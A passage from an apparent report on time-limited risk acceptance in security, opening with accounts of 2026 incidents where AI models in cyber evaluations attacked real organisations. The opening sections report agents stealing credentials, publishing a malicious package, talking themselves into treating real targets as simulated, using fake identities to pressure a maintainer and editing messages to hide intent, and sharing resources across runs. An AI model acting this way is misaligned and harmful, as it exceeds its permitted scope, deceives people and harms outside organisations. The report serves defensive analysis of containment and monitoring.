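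On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from such a test. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records and stopped all its cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations. The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest from April, and all involved test environments from Irregular, a company that evaluates models for AI laboratories. Claude's prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines had live access because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither had noticed.

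In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic considers the most serious harm of the three incidents. The model eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

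In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, Claude had reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if it were on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the system clock showed the year 2026.

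The third incident involved an unreleased research model. After failing to reach its fictional target, it scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's web application through well-known weaknesses. It later noticed that the machine was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

An operator that claims its past relaxations caused no harm should be able to explain how it checked, because harm can go unnoticed. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact before it published had not detected the attacks, and Anthropic's own search had missed one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, adds this fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to a real system from an environment built by the same partner.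 Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

### Misconfigurations and chosen relaxations

Nobody could have accepted the risk in these tests, because nobody in charge of them knew that the internet was open. Testing the setting before each run is the remedy for this kind of misconfiguration, where the actual setting differs from what people believe it to be. When an owner deliberately loosens isolation, any error is in the owner's judgement, which a network test would not reveal, so the owner has to examine the reasons for the access.

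ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) warns against treating that summer's disclosures as one repeated failure. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw, while Anthropic's and Meta's found an open connection. A model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, got out through an overly permissive allowlist, which is something between a mistake and a deliberate choice.

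When two companies share a test, it can also be hard to tell whether looser isolation was deliberate or a mistake. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* states that its environment unintentionally made internet access available, and Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing each exercise's setup with customers. That would help, because a supplier may regard a connection as part of the design while the customer's prompt says there is none. Models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). A laboratory that hires such a supplier depends on the supplier's sandbox, and should either check the network settings itself or record that it has not.

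### Deliberate access at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. It also switched off the developers' classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks, called cyber ranges. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

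The most serious sequence of actions came from a Mythos 5 agent that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

The agent also left messages, accounts and files online for other agents, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left exposed. Open internet access thus let agents in supposedly separate runs help one another.

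AISI's security team noticed unusual outbound traffic on the morning of 28 July, and within about an hour it ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, was surprised that the agents had no network sandbox. Because AISI had also disabled the classifiers, the attacks on real targets did not surprise him at all.

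AISI's case for the access looks weak against the five premises. The agents did need tools, but a stocked mirror could have supplied many of them. Imitating a human attacker is a better reason for a live connection, but AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so a stricter design was available. The remaining controls mostly protected AISI. The virtual machines kept the agents away from its internal systems, and no agent tried to break out of them, but nothing comparable protected outsiders. Allowing the access was also standard for this kind of test. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits it was too slow to revisit that judgement.

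The benefit is the strongest part of the case. AISI exists to discover dangerous behaviour before the public encounters it, and in these runs it saw a model direct social engineering at real people for the first time. AISI can also argue that the access was common practice and that nobody had anticipated behaviour this severe. That defence is weaker because OpenAI had published its account four days before the runs began, and Anthropic had already stopped its own cyber evaluations in response. Although four days is a short time for an institution to react, a test can be paused quickly.

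### Whether some tests need the internet

Irregular argues that controlled internet access during testing is "at times critical". Real attackers use the internet, so a model tested offline may appear less dangerous than it is, and its developer may release it with too few safeguards. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reported Irregular's position as a claim that full testing requires some internet access.

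Irregular's critics mostly don't address that claim and instead dispute the company's account of what went wrong. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, points out that Irregular gives three explanations for the clash between the fictional company's name and a real website: human error, the real site's obscurity, and the constant appearance of new domains. Checking names before every run, one of Irregular's proposed remedies, would address only the last. The account also gives no total number of incidents, no dates and no named owners for the repairs, and Woodward says that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Justin Elze of TrustedSec, a security consultancy, thought that Irregular should have solved its monitoring problems before selling tests.

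These criticisms do not refute the need for access, but they matter because a tester that asks for a live connection is also asking others to trust its containment. Irregular's own description of monitoring adds to the doubt, because existing tools flag most of the attacks that a model is supposed to make during a test, and the unauthorised ones usually came late, after hundreds of steps. If a monitor cannot easily distinguish authorised attacks from unauthorised ones, containment has to depend mostly on the network.

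Irregular gives no measurement of how much realism a test loses offline. A laboratory could estimate it by running an exercise offline, then repeating a few runs through a gateway with a person watching. If the scores barely differ, the gateway access was unnecessary. A large difference would be much better evidence that the test needs access than a general appeal to realism, although a few runs might not be enough to detect it.

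### Anthropic's conditions for resuming

Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) sets out the practices under which it resumed outside cyber evaluations. These practices apply to partners that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic says it also follows them internally.

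By default, evaluations run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access except a connection to the model's own API. The access keys stay outside the sandbox, and the tester verifies this setup before every evaluation. The tester should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. These precautions fit the US agencies' advice to use AI for such tests only where an action outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems.

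Testers also have to confirm that the exercise can be solved, because agents that cannot reach a target tend to look for other ways to finish. AISI also had this problem when errors in some of its prompts led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although the agent misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too. Anthropic wants every prompt to list the permitted targets and actions, and to phrase the limits as instructions. If the internet connection turns out to be open, "you should not access the internet" is still a clear rule, whereas "you do not have internet access" is false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated. Finally, a monitor that has been given the scope must watch each run and, if the model leaves that scope, alert a person and end the exercise.

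Some evaluations may still get internet access. For those, Anthropic will work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. This is a sensible test of containment, but the published conditions do not require the tester to show that an offline version would fail, and they set no end date for an exception. They also depend on detection, which Irregular describes as the hard part. A gateway that allows traffic only to a short list of destinations would make an exception safer, because it still limits connections when the monitor misses something.

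ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* notes that Anthropic resumed testing before it had finished investigating the incidents. Resuming early is defensible if the new containment would hold whatever the cause turns out to be, but would be harder to defend if safety depended on the model behaving better.

AISI has drawn a similar lesson and now requires its staff to actively justify internet access. Under the US guidance, companies should carry out a structured risk assessment before each training run, evaluation or deployment, and start or resume only when their leadership is satisfied, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. Before restarting agents after an incident, they should also confirm that monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident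 practices*.

### What the permission should name

A usable permission names the workload, the model, the destinations and the data in enough detail for someone else to check whether it covers a given run. A permission for "internet access during cyber tests" is too broad, since it would have covered everything AISI's agents did. The wording below is illustrative.

| Field | Too broad | Specific enough to check |
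|---|---|---|
| Workload | Cyber evaluations | One named exercise, at a stated version, for up to 40 runs |
| Model | Frontier models | One named model and version, with its classifiers off |
| Destinations | The internet | Downloads only, from an internal mirror that holds 30 listed tools |
| Data | Nothing sensitive | The exercise's own files, with no credentials for any outside service |

The permission should specify the workload, because the same connection carries different risks in different jobs. An agent that summarises web pages has little reason to attack anyone, but an agent in a capture-the-flag exercise is told to attack and rewarded for persistence. The permission should also state the number of runs, since a rare failure becomes likely over thousands of attempts.

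The permission should specify what the agent may do at each destination. AISI's agents needed to download tools, but the open connection also let them create accounts, send messages and propose changes to other people's code. OpenAI notes that AISI's prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but didn't explain how the agents were allowed to use the wider internet. Writing "downloads only" in the permission would have exposed that gap, and a download mirror would have enforced the limit.

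Naming the data protects the operator's own secrets and customers. Anthropic's tests ran on infrastructure with no access to either, but that did not protect the companies that Claude attacked. Anthropic now says that an advanced agent is a substantial threat even in an environment without sensitive data, so the absence of such data is a weak argument for allowing open network access.

### Why a new model needs a new decision

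AISI's figures show that behaviour can depend heavily on the model. Of the 122 runs, 43 used Mythos 5 and 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had the same open internet in the remaining 44 runs, and AISI attributes none of the 19 actions to them. The figures don't give reliable rates, because the numbers are small and most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, but they do show that dozens of uneventful runs with some models were poor evidence about how another would behave.

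A more capable model can change several premises of a risk acceptance at once. It may defeat controls that contained its predecessor, and it can do more harm if it escapes. It may also no longer need the looser access, for instance because it can write a tool that an older model had to download.

Newer models are not always worse in this respect. In Anthropic's three July incidents, only the most recent model stopped on its own once it recognised that the target was real. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The new decision may therefore favour or reject looser isolation, but it should be based on tests of the new model.

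A fresh decision for each new version can be short if the team repeats the escape test, checks the network, confirms that the work still needs the access, and takes the results to the same risk owner. Laboratories will object that they test new versions too often to reopen every permission each time, and Irregular says that its evaluations typically have to be finished within 48 to 72 hours. When there is no time for even a short review, the team can run the exercise offline.

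The risk owner should also reconsider the decision if safeguards are removed, even if the model's name stays the same. Anthropic says the classifiers on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in the July incidents, so permission granted for the released version does not cover the same model with its classifiers switched off.

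## How long an acceptance should last

A risk acceptance that specifies its workload and model still needs an end date. Organisations often take the time limit from an official scheme, where limits range from 12 hours to more than six months. Most of these limits govern how quickly someone must fix or mitigate a flaw, not how long an organisation may knowingly accept it.

### Official limits

CISA can issue binding operational directives, which US federal civilian agencies must follow. Its *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the repair deadline for each flaw on whether the affected machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether a successful attacker gains total or partial control.

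The security vendor Tenable lists the resulting deadlines in *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). Agencies have three days to fix a KEV flaw that gives an attacker total control, and must also look for signs that someone has already exploited it (forensic triage). Other combinations allow three, 14 or 60 days, and the least dangerous flaws can wait for the next system upgrade. These are calendar days, according to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026). When CISA tried the scheme on one large agency's flaws, only 1% fell into the three-day group and more than 60% could wait for an upgrade. Agencies must meet the deadlines from 7 December 2026.

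CISA (2026) presents the directive as an improvement on the two earlier ones it replaces. BOD 19-02, from 2019, set deadlines by severity, allowing 15 days for critical flaws and 30 days for high-severity ones on internet-accessible systems. BOD 22-01, from 2021, based deadlines on known exploitation. It allowed 14 days for most flaws in KEV and six months for older ones, and agencies that missed a deadline faced no penalty, according to SecurityWeek.

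All three directives govern repair. Wiley's alert, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, notes that the new directive does not address flaws that have no patch, and that agencies that have severe difficulty installing one must contact CISA. Cybersecurity Dive warns that an agency may have to disconnect a critical system while it waits for the vendor. An operator whose vendor needs five weeks to supply a patch would miss a deadline of three or 14 days and would still have to decide whether to keep the service running.

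CISA's exposure question also suits code execution environments poorly. According to Tenable, a machine is publicly exposed if someone outside the agency's network can reach it at a routable internet address. Sandbox hosts often sit behind other servers and have no such address, even though they constantly run strangers' programs. FedRAMP's question suits a sandbox better because it asks whether anything sent from the internet could reach the vulnerable component, even through several other systems. But FedRAMP's suggested remedy, filtering out harmful input before it arrives, is much less useful when the input is a customer's program.

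FedRAMP's new limits replace a process that gave providers 30 days to deal with high-risk flaws, according to *FedRAMP 20x Just Closed the Cadence Gap. CSPs Have Months, Not Years* (Litoborski, 2026). The new limits range from 12 hours to 192 days, depending on the possible harm to federal agencies, whether the flaw is likely to be exploitable and reachable from the internet, and the provider's certification class. These limits are recommendations, but providers must follow a separate rule on labelling old flaws as accepted. A provider meets a limit by repairing or mitigating the flaw to reduce the possible harm to agencies.

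Suppose the kernel flaw in the invented example affected a service in Class C, the second strictest of FedRAMP's four classes, and an attacker could use it to cripple the work of several agencies. The provider would have two days from completing its evaluation to reduce that harm. It could not obtain a new GPU driver in that time, but it might be able to move customers into separate virtual machines, and a longer limit would then apply to the remaining risk. These limits are sensible for a flaw that nobody can fix yet, because they push the provider to reduce the harm while it waits for a fix.

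FedRAMP sets no end date for acceptance. The 192 days only determine when a provider must label an open flaw as accepted. The provider must then explain the acceptance but need not say when it will end, whereas for other open flaws it reports when it next expects to reduce the harm. FedRAMP also suggests that agencies generally need to review accepted flaws only when a provider adds them or when the agency's own use of the service changes. A provider could therefore keep an accepted flaw for years without breaking the rules, unless the flaw entered KEV.

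The 180-day limit in CMMC, the certification programme for US defence contractors, comes closer to a time-limited acceptance. TrustedSec's *CMMC Conditional Status* explains that a contractor can get conditional status if it scores at least 80%, has certain controls in place and writes a plan for each requirement it does not yet meet. It can win contracts with that status, which lasts at most 180 days, according to the Federal Register (2025). If the contractor has not closed out its plan by then, its status expires under the Code of Federal Regulations' *32 CFR 170.21* (2024). The government thus knowingly relies on a contractor with security gaps until a stated date. The original 2020 version of CMMC allowed no open plans, so the 180-day allowance loosened the programme. It applies to gaps that exist at the time of assessment, not to a temporary deficiency that appears later, such as a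 kernel flaw.

On 13 July 2026 the US Department of War (the defence department) suspended the phase of CMMC due to begin in November, which would have required outside assessments for contractors with sensitive information. McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) reports that a task force had 60 days to recommend "realistic, scalable security measures". Self-assessments continue, and Pivot Point Security (2026) says that contractors who obtain conditional status through one still have 180 days to close their plans.

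### Four ways to choose a date

The simplest policy sets a maximum term for each level of severity, such as 14 days for a critical flaw and 30 for a high one. It is quick to apply and stops a risk owner from accepting a risk for six months to protect a launch. But the term then depends on the severity rating, which can be disputed. Rejecting one disputed change in the CVSS calculation lowered the kernel flaw's score from 10.0 to 8.8, which would extend the term from 14 days to 30. The policy also gives no term for a loosened control, which has no score. People tend to treat a maximum as the normal term. FedRAMP has had to remind providers that its own limits and CISA's are maximums, and that they should usually act much faster.

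Many teams prefer to end an acceptance on the expected date of the fix, because it then needs no renewal if the patch arrives on time. In the kernel example, that would be five weeks, plus a few days to test the driver and drain the machines. For a loosened control, the equivalent date is when a package mirror or gateway will be ready. But a vendor's schedule has nothing to do with the danger. A slower vendor would mean a longer acceptance, even for a worse flaw, and every delay would seem to justify an extension. The exit plan should include the expected date however long the acceptance lasts, and the acceptance should end early if the driver ships early.

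An operator can also tie the acceptance to the next planned change, such as a maintenance window or a rebuild of the cluster. This adds little work because the operator has to drain the machines anyway. CISA's directive does the same for the least urgent flaws, which agencies fix when the machine next receives "a scheduled major upgrade or rebuild", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. This approach also works well for test permissions, since access granted for 40 runs can end with the fortieth. Planned changes often slip, however, so the record also needs a calendar date.

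The remaining method limits total exposure. The risk owner decides how large a chance of compromise is tolerable over the whole period, and the security owner estimates how quickly that chance builds up. This takes more work and depends on numbers that nobody knows precisely, but it bases the expiry date on the danger and the controls in place, which the other methods largely ignore.

An operator can use all four and take the earliest date. If the exposure limit is reached before the fix is due, the operator has to strengthen its controls, ask a suitably senior person to accept a higher limit, or stop the service.

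### Deriving a term from an exposure limit

Let λ (lambda) be the rate of compromise: the chance per week that an attacker causes the harm in question, if nobody has done so yet. Over a very short time dt, the chance is λ × dt. Let S(t) be the chance that the service gets through t weeks unharmed. To get through a little longer, it must survive the first t weeks and then the extra moment, so S(t + dt) = S(t) × (1 − λdt). S therefore shrinks at the rate λS, and since S(0) = 1, it follows that S(t) = e^(−λt). The chance of at least one compromise by time t is what remains:

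1 − e^(−λt)

If the risk owner will tolerate a chance of at most p, then 1 − e^(−λt) must not exceed p. Rearranging gives the longest acceptable term:

t = −ln(1 − p) / λ

For small limits this is close to p divided by λ, which most people can work out in their heads.

In the kernel example, each GPU customer now has a separate virtual machine, and the harm is that one customer's code reaches another customer's data. The security owner guesses that each week has a 10% chance of a serious attempt to break out of a virtual machine, and that such an attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding, which gives a rate of about 0.5% a week. The risk owner sets a limit of 2% on the chance of harm over the whole term, so the longest term is −ln(0.98) / 0.005, or 4.04 weeks. A colleague thinks attempts are twice as likely, which would make the rate 1% and the term 2.02 weeks. The risk owner has no good way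 to tell who is right and chooses 14 days. The inputs are all illustrative.

| Rate of compromise per week | Longest term within a 2% limit | Chance of compromise over five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 8.1 weeks | 1.2% |
| 0.5% | 4.0 weeks | 2.5% |
| 1% | 2.0 weeks | 4.9% |
| 5% | 2.8 days | 22% |

The same service might have had a rate of 5% before the move, when customers still shared a kernel. At these rates, separate virtual machines make the acceptable term ten times as long. An operator that needs more time can therefore usually gain more of it by improving its controls than by raising the limit from 2% to 3%.

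Exposure also begins before anyone signs the acceptance. Three days on a shared kernel at 5% a week carry slightly more risk than four weeks in separate virtual machines at 0.5% a week. If the operator took three days to move its customers, it had already run as large a risk as the one the owner is now considering. It should search the logs from those days before assuming the service wasn't compromised. CISA's forensic triage serves the same purpose for flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

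The limit needs to cover the whole time that the flaw stays open. At the higher rate, a constant 1% a week, each 14-day term carries a 2% chance of compromise, however many quiet weeks came before it. Terms that each seem acceptable alone together give a 41% chance over a year. The risk owner should therefore count later terms against the original 2% limit, which the first 14 days would almost use up if the colleague is right. Continuing would then require evidence for a lower rate, stronger controls or an openly higher limit.

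The risks from separate acceptances also add up. If an operator has ten unrelated acceptances, each with a 2% chance of ending in a compromise, the chance of at least one compromise is about 18%. Someone who can see the whole register should set a risk limit for the environment as well as for each flaw.

### When the rate is rising

A constant rate is a reasonable simplification over two weeks but a poor one over six months. CISA warns in its directive that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and exploitation of the flaw it fixes, and it plans to review the deadlines each year to decide whether to shorten them, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

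Suppose the rate starts at λ₀ and doubles every d weeks, so that after t weeks it is λ₀ × 2^(t/d). The accumulated exposure, which was simply λt before, becomes:

λ₀ × (d / ln 2) × (2^(t/d) − 1)

Setting this equal to −ln(1 − p) and solving for t gives the longest term:

t = d × log₂(1 + ln 2 × (−ln(1 − p)) / (λ₀ × d))

With a starting rate of 0.5% a week and a limit of 10%, an acceptance could last 21 weeks if the rate stayed constant. If the rate doubles every four months (17.3 weeks), the term falls to about 15 weeks. If it doubles once a year, the term is between 18 and 19 weeks. The four-month figure is an assumption. Growth in what AI models can do does not lead directly to a matching growth in attacks on one service, and counts of how quickly attackers use new flaws differ even in the direction of the trend they show.

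Growth in the rate of compromise makes little difference to a short acceptance. With the 2% limit, a rate that doubles every four months shortens the term only from 4.0 weeks to 3.7. Growth matters much more for loosened controls, which tend to stay loosened for months. An operator that used CMMC's 180 days for a risk of 0.5% a week would face a 12% chance of compromise at a constant rate, and a 20% chance if the rate doubled every four months. Six months is very long for a weakness in a sandbox that runs strangers' code, though it may be reasonable for a contractor that has to rewrite its procedures.

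### Counting runs instead of weeks

For some permissions, calendar time is the wrong measure. A laboratory that loosens isolation for an evaluation might do 40 runs in a month or 40,000, and each one is another chance for something to go wrong. If each run has a chance q of causing an incident, and the runs are independent, the chance that all n runs pass safely is (1 − q)^n. The chance of at least one incident is therefore:

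1 − (1 − q)^n

Anthropic's July 2026 review gives a very rough value for q. It found three incidents in 141,006 cyber evaluation runs, or about one per 47,000. At that rate, the chance of at least one incident is 0.09% in 40 runs, 2.1% in 1,000 runs and 19% in 10,000 runs. A 2% limit would allow about 950 runs.

These results are less precise than they look. The three incidents involved six runs, and counting runs instead of incidents would double q and halve the permitted number. The review also missed an incident that Anthropic found later. Even if the count were complete and the runs independent, three events in a sample of this size would give a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000.

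The runs were not independent, though. All six had an open network because of the same misunderstanding, and four of them belonged to a single evaluation. Runs in that evaluation were much more dangerous than average, and runs in a properly sealed sandbox were much safer. The 141,006 runs therefore amount to far fewer separate tests of whether the network was closed. The number of separately configured environments would better indicate how much the review can show.

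When incidents share a cause, fewer batches of runs have incidents than the independent formula implies, but those that do have more of them. Suppose a laboratory does its runs in batches of 1,000, and one batch in 100 has an open network by mistake. Each run in an open batch has a 0.2% chance of an incident, and runs in the other batches have none. The average is one incident per 50,000 runs, close to Anthropic's figure. The independent formula gives a 2.0% chance of at least one incident in a batch, but the true chance is 0.86%. A batch with an open network has two incidents on average.

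One network check before a batch starts could prevent every incident in it, whereas halving the number of runs would not close an open network. After one incident, the laboratory knows that the batch has an open network, so the chance of an incident in the next run is one in 500 instead of one in 50,000. The permission should therefore require a network test for each environment and end the whole batch after the first incident, even if permitted runs remain.

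### The objection that the rates are guesses

A sceptical risk owner could object that nobody has measured this service's rate of compromise, and that a formula makes a guess look like a calculation. The formula is also easy to abuse, because a team that wants eight weeks instead of four only has to halve its estimate of λ. The resulting record may look more rigorous than one that gives the team's need for eight weeks as the reason.

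The objection is right about the inputs, but an owner who chooses a date without a formula also relies on a guess about the rate, and nobody else can see that guess. Running the calculation backwards shows it. Waiting the full five weeks for the driver stays within a 2% limit only if the rate is no higher than 0.4% a week, or about one compromise in five years of running the service in this condition. A reviewer who has never thought about weekly rates can still judge whether five years is plausible for a service that sells code execution to strangers and has a public root flaw in its customers' virtual machines.

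Comparing assumptions also shows which disagreements matter. In the kernel example, the security owner's and the colleague's estimates differ by a factor of two, but two weeks is acceptable on either estimate, so they can sign for two weeks without resolving the disagreement. If they wanted four weeks, they would have to find out whether attempts are as rare as the security owner thinks, perhaps by checking how often customers' programs have probed the sandbox.

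Sometimes the estimates are too far apart to set a useful term. If reasonable estimates of the rate run from 0.1% to 10% a week, a 2% limit would allow anything from less than a day and a half to 20 weeks. The risk owner should then use a severity cap and a short term, or stop the workload until somebody knows more. The same applies when the worst harm would fall on outsiders who never agreed to the risk.

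### Review triggers

A team chooses an expiry date based on what it knows at the time. A review trigger is an event that reopens the acceptance before that date because the team's estimate may no longer hold. CISA's deadlines work in a similar way. Tenable explains that a deadline shortens as soon as CISA adds the flaw to KEV, and lengthens if an agency takes the affected machine off the public internet.

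Suppose the kernel example runs for one week with a 0.5% weekly chance of compromise, and somebody then publishes an exploit that makes compromise ten times as likely. The first week has used about a quarter of the 2% limit. At the new rate of 5% a week, the remaining 1.5% would last about two days instead of three weeks.

Triggers are useful only if two people would agree on whether one has occurred. The wording below is illustrative.

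| Trigger | Wording that someone can check |
|---|---|
| Published exploit | Anyone publishes working code for this flaw, or a credible researcher reports having it, for any version of the affected software |
| KEV listing | The flaw appears in CISA's catalogue or in VulnCheck's longer list |
| New model | The environment is about to run a model or version that the acceptance does not name, or a named model with safeguards removed |
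| Changed workload | The service adds a new type of customer, data or hardware, or exceeds the stated number of sessions or runs |
| Failed control | A listed control fails its test, or nobody carries out the test on time |
| Unexplained alert | Nobody can explain a security alert from a covered machine within four hours |

A published exploit should trigger a review of the acceptance even if it targets a different kernel version, since adapting an exploit is usually easier than writing one. If the review finds that the exploit cannot work in this environment, the acceptance can continue. There is little time for the review, because attackers have sometimes begun within hours of disclosure.

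Because a KEV listing follows real attacks, the review has to check for past intrusion as well as future risk. Operators can follow the order of work in CISA's guidance for its most urgent cases, as summarised by Inside Privacy. Within two hours of the listing, an agency establishes whether its systems are affected. It then collects evidence from memory, which a restart would destroy, before installing the patch. Within 72 hours, it reports in writing on any signs of intrusion. But an operator that waits for the listing may start late. Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, says that VulnCheck, the company he works for, often has evidence of exploitation days, months or even years before a flaw enters KEV.

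A new model may try to leave its sandbox more often and succeed more often when it tries, which would change both parts of the estimate in the kernel example. The team should therefore review the acceptance before launching the model in that environment.

Changes in workload are easier to miss because they often look like commercial success. If the number of customers doubles and each is as likely as before to be hostile, the rate of attempts doubles and the acceptable term halves, even though the kernel, the firewall and the score are unchanged. The record should state the number of customers or sessions the estimate is based on, so that ordinary usage figures can trigger the review.

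When a control fails, the rate may return to what it was before the operator introduced the control. If the virtual machines turned out not to separate customers, the 14-day acceptance would have been based on a rate of 0.5% a week when the real rate was nearer 5%. Tests have to be frequent enough to catch such a failure in time. For components whose settings are likely to change, FedRAMP recommends a check every seven days in its strictest class and every three months in its least strict. A three-monthly check would probably not fall within a 14-day acceptance, so the operator in the example would do better to test its network rules and machine separation every day.

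An unexplained alert may mean that the compromise has already happened, in which case estimating its future likelihood doesn't help. The operator should isolate the affected machine before holding the review, much as AISI stopped its agents in July 2026 before investigating. Four hours may be too long where capable agents are running, and a laboratory could reasonably allow 15 minutes.

Triggers can justify ending an acceptance sooner, but they are a poor reason to make it last longer, because they only respond to changes that somebody notices. An attacker who builds an exploit and keeps it private sets off no trigger, and neither does a slow rise in the number of people able to build one. The expiry date covers those cases, provided that something happens when it arrives.

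## Review, renewal and what happens at expiry

When a risk acceptance expires, the organisation has to repair the flaw or restore the control, stop the work, or make a new decision to continue. The service will usually keep running even if the organisation does nothing, so a good review process makes inaction harder.

### Going through a review

The security owner should start reviewing a 14-day acceptance about three working days before it expires, so that the risk owner can decide while it is still in force. Most of the work is finding out what has changed since the acceptance was signed.

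The reason for the acceptance may have disappeared without anyone noticing. A customer whose job needed the old kernel may have left, or another team may have finished the package mirror that was missing when the owner signed. For a loosened network rule, the team can quickly check the traffic logs. If no job has used the permitted address since the last review, the team can block it that day and watch for complaints.

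The security owner then looks up exploit reports, KEV and EPSS again, dating each result, to check whether exploitability has changed. A quiet period is only weak evidence about how likely attempts are. In the invented kernel example, the security owner guessed that each week had a 10% chance of a serious attempt to break out of a virtual machine, and a colleague guessed 20%. Two weeks without an attempt would barely help to decide between these guesses, because that would happen 81% of the time if the security owner is right (0.9²) and 64% of the time if the colleague is (0.8²).

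Every control in the record needs a new test, preferably with the latest public exploit. Suppose the separation between virtual machines had stopped working, returning the risk of compromise to about 5% a week. A team that tests daily would have been exposed to that risk for at most a day, with about a 0.7% chance of compromise. A team that waited for the review on day 14 could have faced a chance of almost 10%, nearly five times the limit for the whole acceptance. After a failed test, the team should look for signs of intrusion before it discusses renewal.

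Progress on the repair should be something a reviewer can see, such as a driver build that loads on a test machine, rather than another email from the vendor promising a fix. Listing every delivery date the vendor has given helps reviewers notice when the fix keeps being postponed and may never arrive.

The scope of an exception can grow without anyone changing the record. Kyverno, an open-source program that enforces rules on what may run in a Kubernetes cluster, lets administrators write exceptions to those rules. One example in Kyverno's *Policy Exceptions* lets any workload whose name starts with "legacy-app" run as root. A developer could bring a new program under that exception by giving its name the same prefix. The reviewer should list the machines and programs that the exception covers today and compare them with those in the record.

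Finally, the risk owner should consider whether they would accept the same terms if they had first learned of the flaw that morning. If not, their acceptance two weeks earlier is a poor reason to renew.

### Reminders and automatic expiry

When an acceptance ends, some organisations only send the owner a reminder. Others have the system restore the control or stop the workload unless somebody has renewed it. The two approaches differ most when nobody acts, perhaps because the owner is busy, on leave or no longer at the company. The risk then stays open if there was only a reminder, while automatic expiry ends it.

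Automatic expiry works well for a loosened control, such as a firewall rule that allows extra access, because the firewall can remove the rule. The job that needed the access fails, but the rest of the service keeps running. With a known flaw, there is no control to restore, so the only automatic action is to stop the affected workload.

If the environment shuts down when an acceptance expires, a missed email could cut off paying customers. A sudden stop may also destroy unsaved work or interrupt a training run that has taken weeks. Teams that have had such an outage will probably ask for longer terms next time, which would undo much of the benefit of a time limit.

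The exposure calculation helps an operator decide how strict to be about expiry. If the chance of compromise is 0.5% a week, one extra day adds about 0.07 percentage points, which is small compared with the certainty of an outage. At 5% a week, an extra day adds 0.7 points, more than a third of a 2% limit. An operator could therefore let an on-call executive grant a single 24-hour extension when the rate is low and any harm would stay inside the company. The operator should allow no extension when isolation is weak or when people outside the company would be harmed. Any extra day should count towards the limit.

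Operators can also make the stop less abrupt by setting expiry for 10 a.m. on a working day, warning the owner a week before and again two days before, and refusing new sessions while existing ones finish. The team should first test closing the rule on one machine, because other software, such as log collection, may have come to depend on the open route.

### How tools handle end dates

The end date is optional in the tools organisations use to record exceptions. Azure Policy and Kyverno apply rules to cloud resources and clusters, while OSV-Scanner, Trivy and Snyk scan software for known flaws and read a file of findings to ignore. The table draws on documentation from Microsoft, Kyverno's *Cleanup Policy*, Google's *Configuration*, Trivy's *Filtering* and Snyk.

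| Tool | Where the end date goes | Without a date | On the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Policy | `expiresOn` | The exemption has no end | Azure keeps the record but stops honouring the exemption |
| Kyverno | A time-to-live label on the exception | The exception stays until somebody deletes it | Kyverno deletes the exception, if it has permission to |
| OSV-Scanner | `ignoreUntil` for a flaw, `effectiveUntil` for a package | The finding stays hidden | The scanner reports the finding again |
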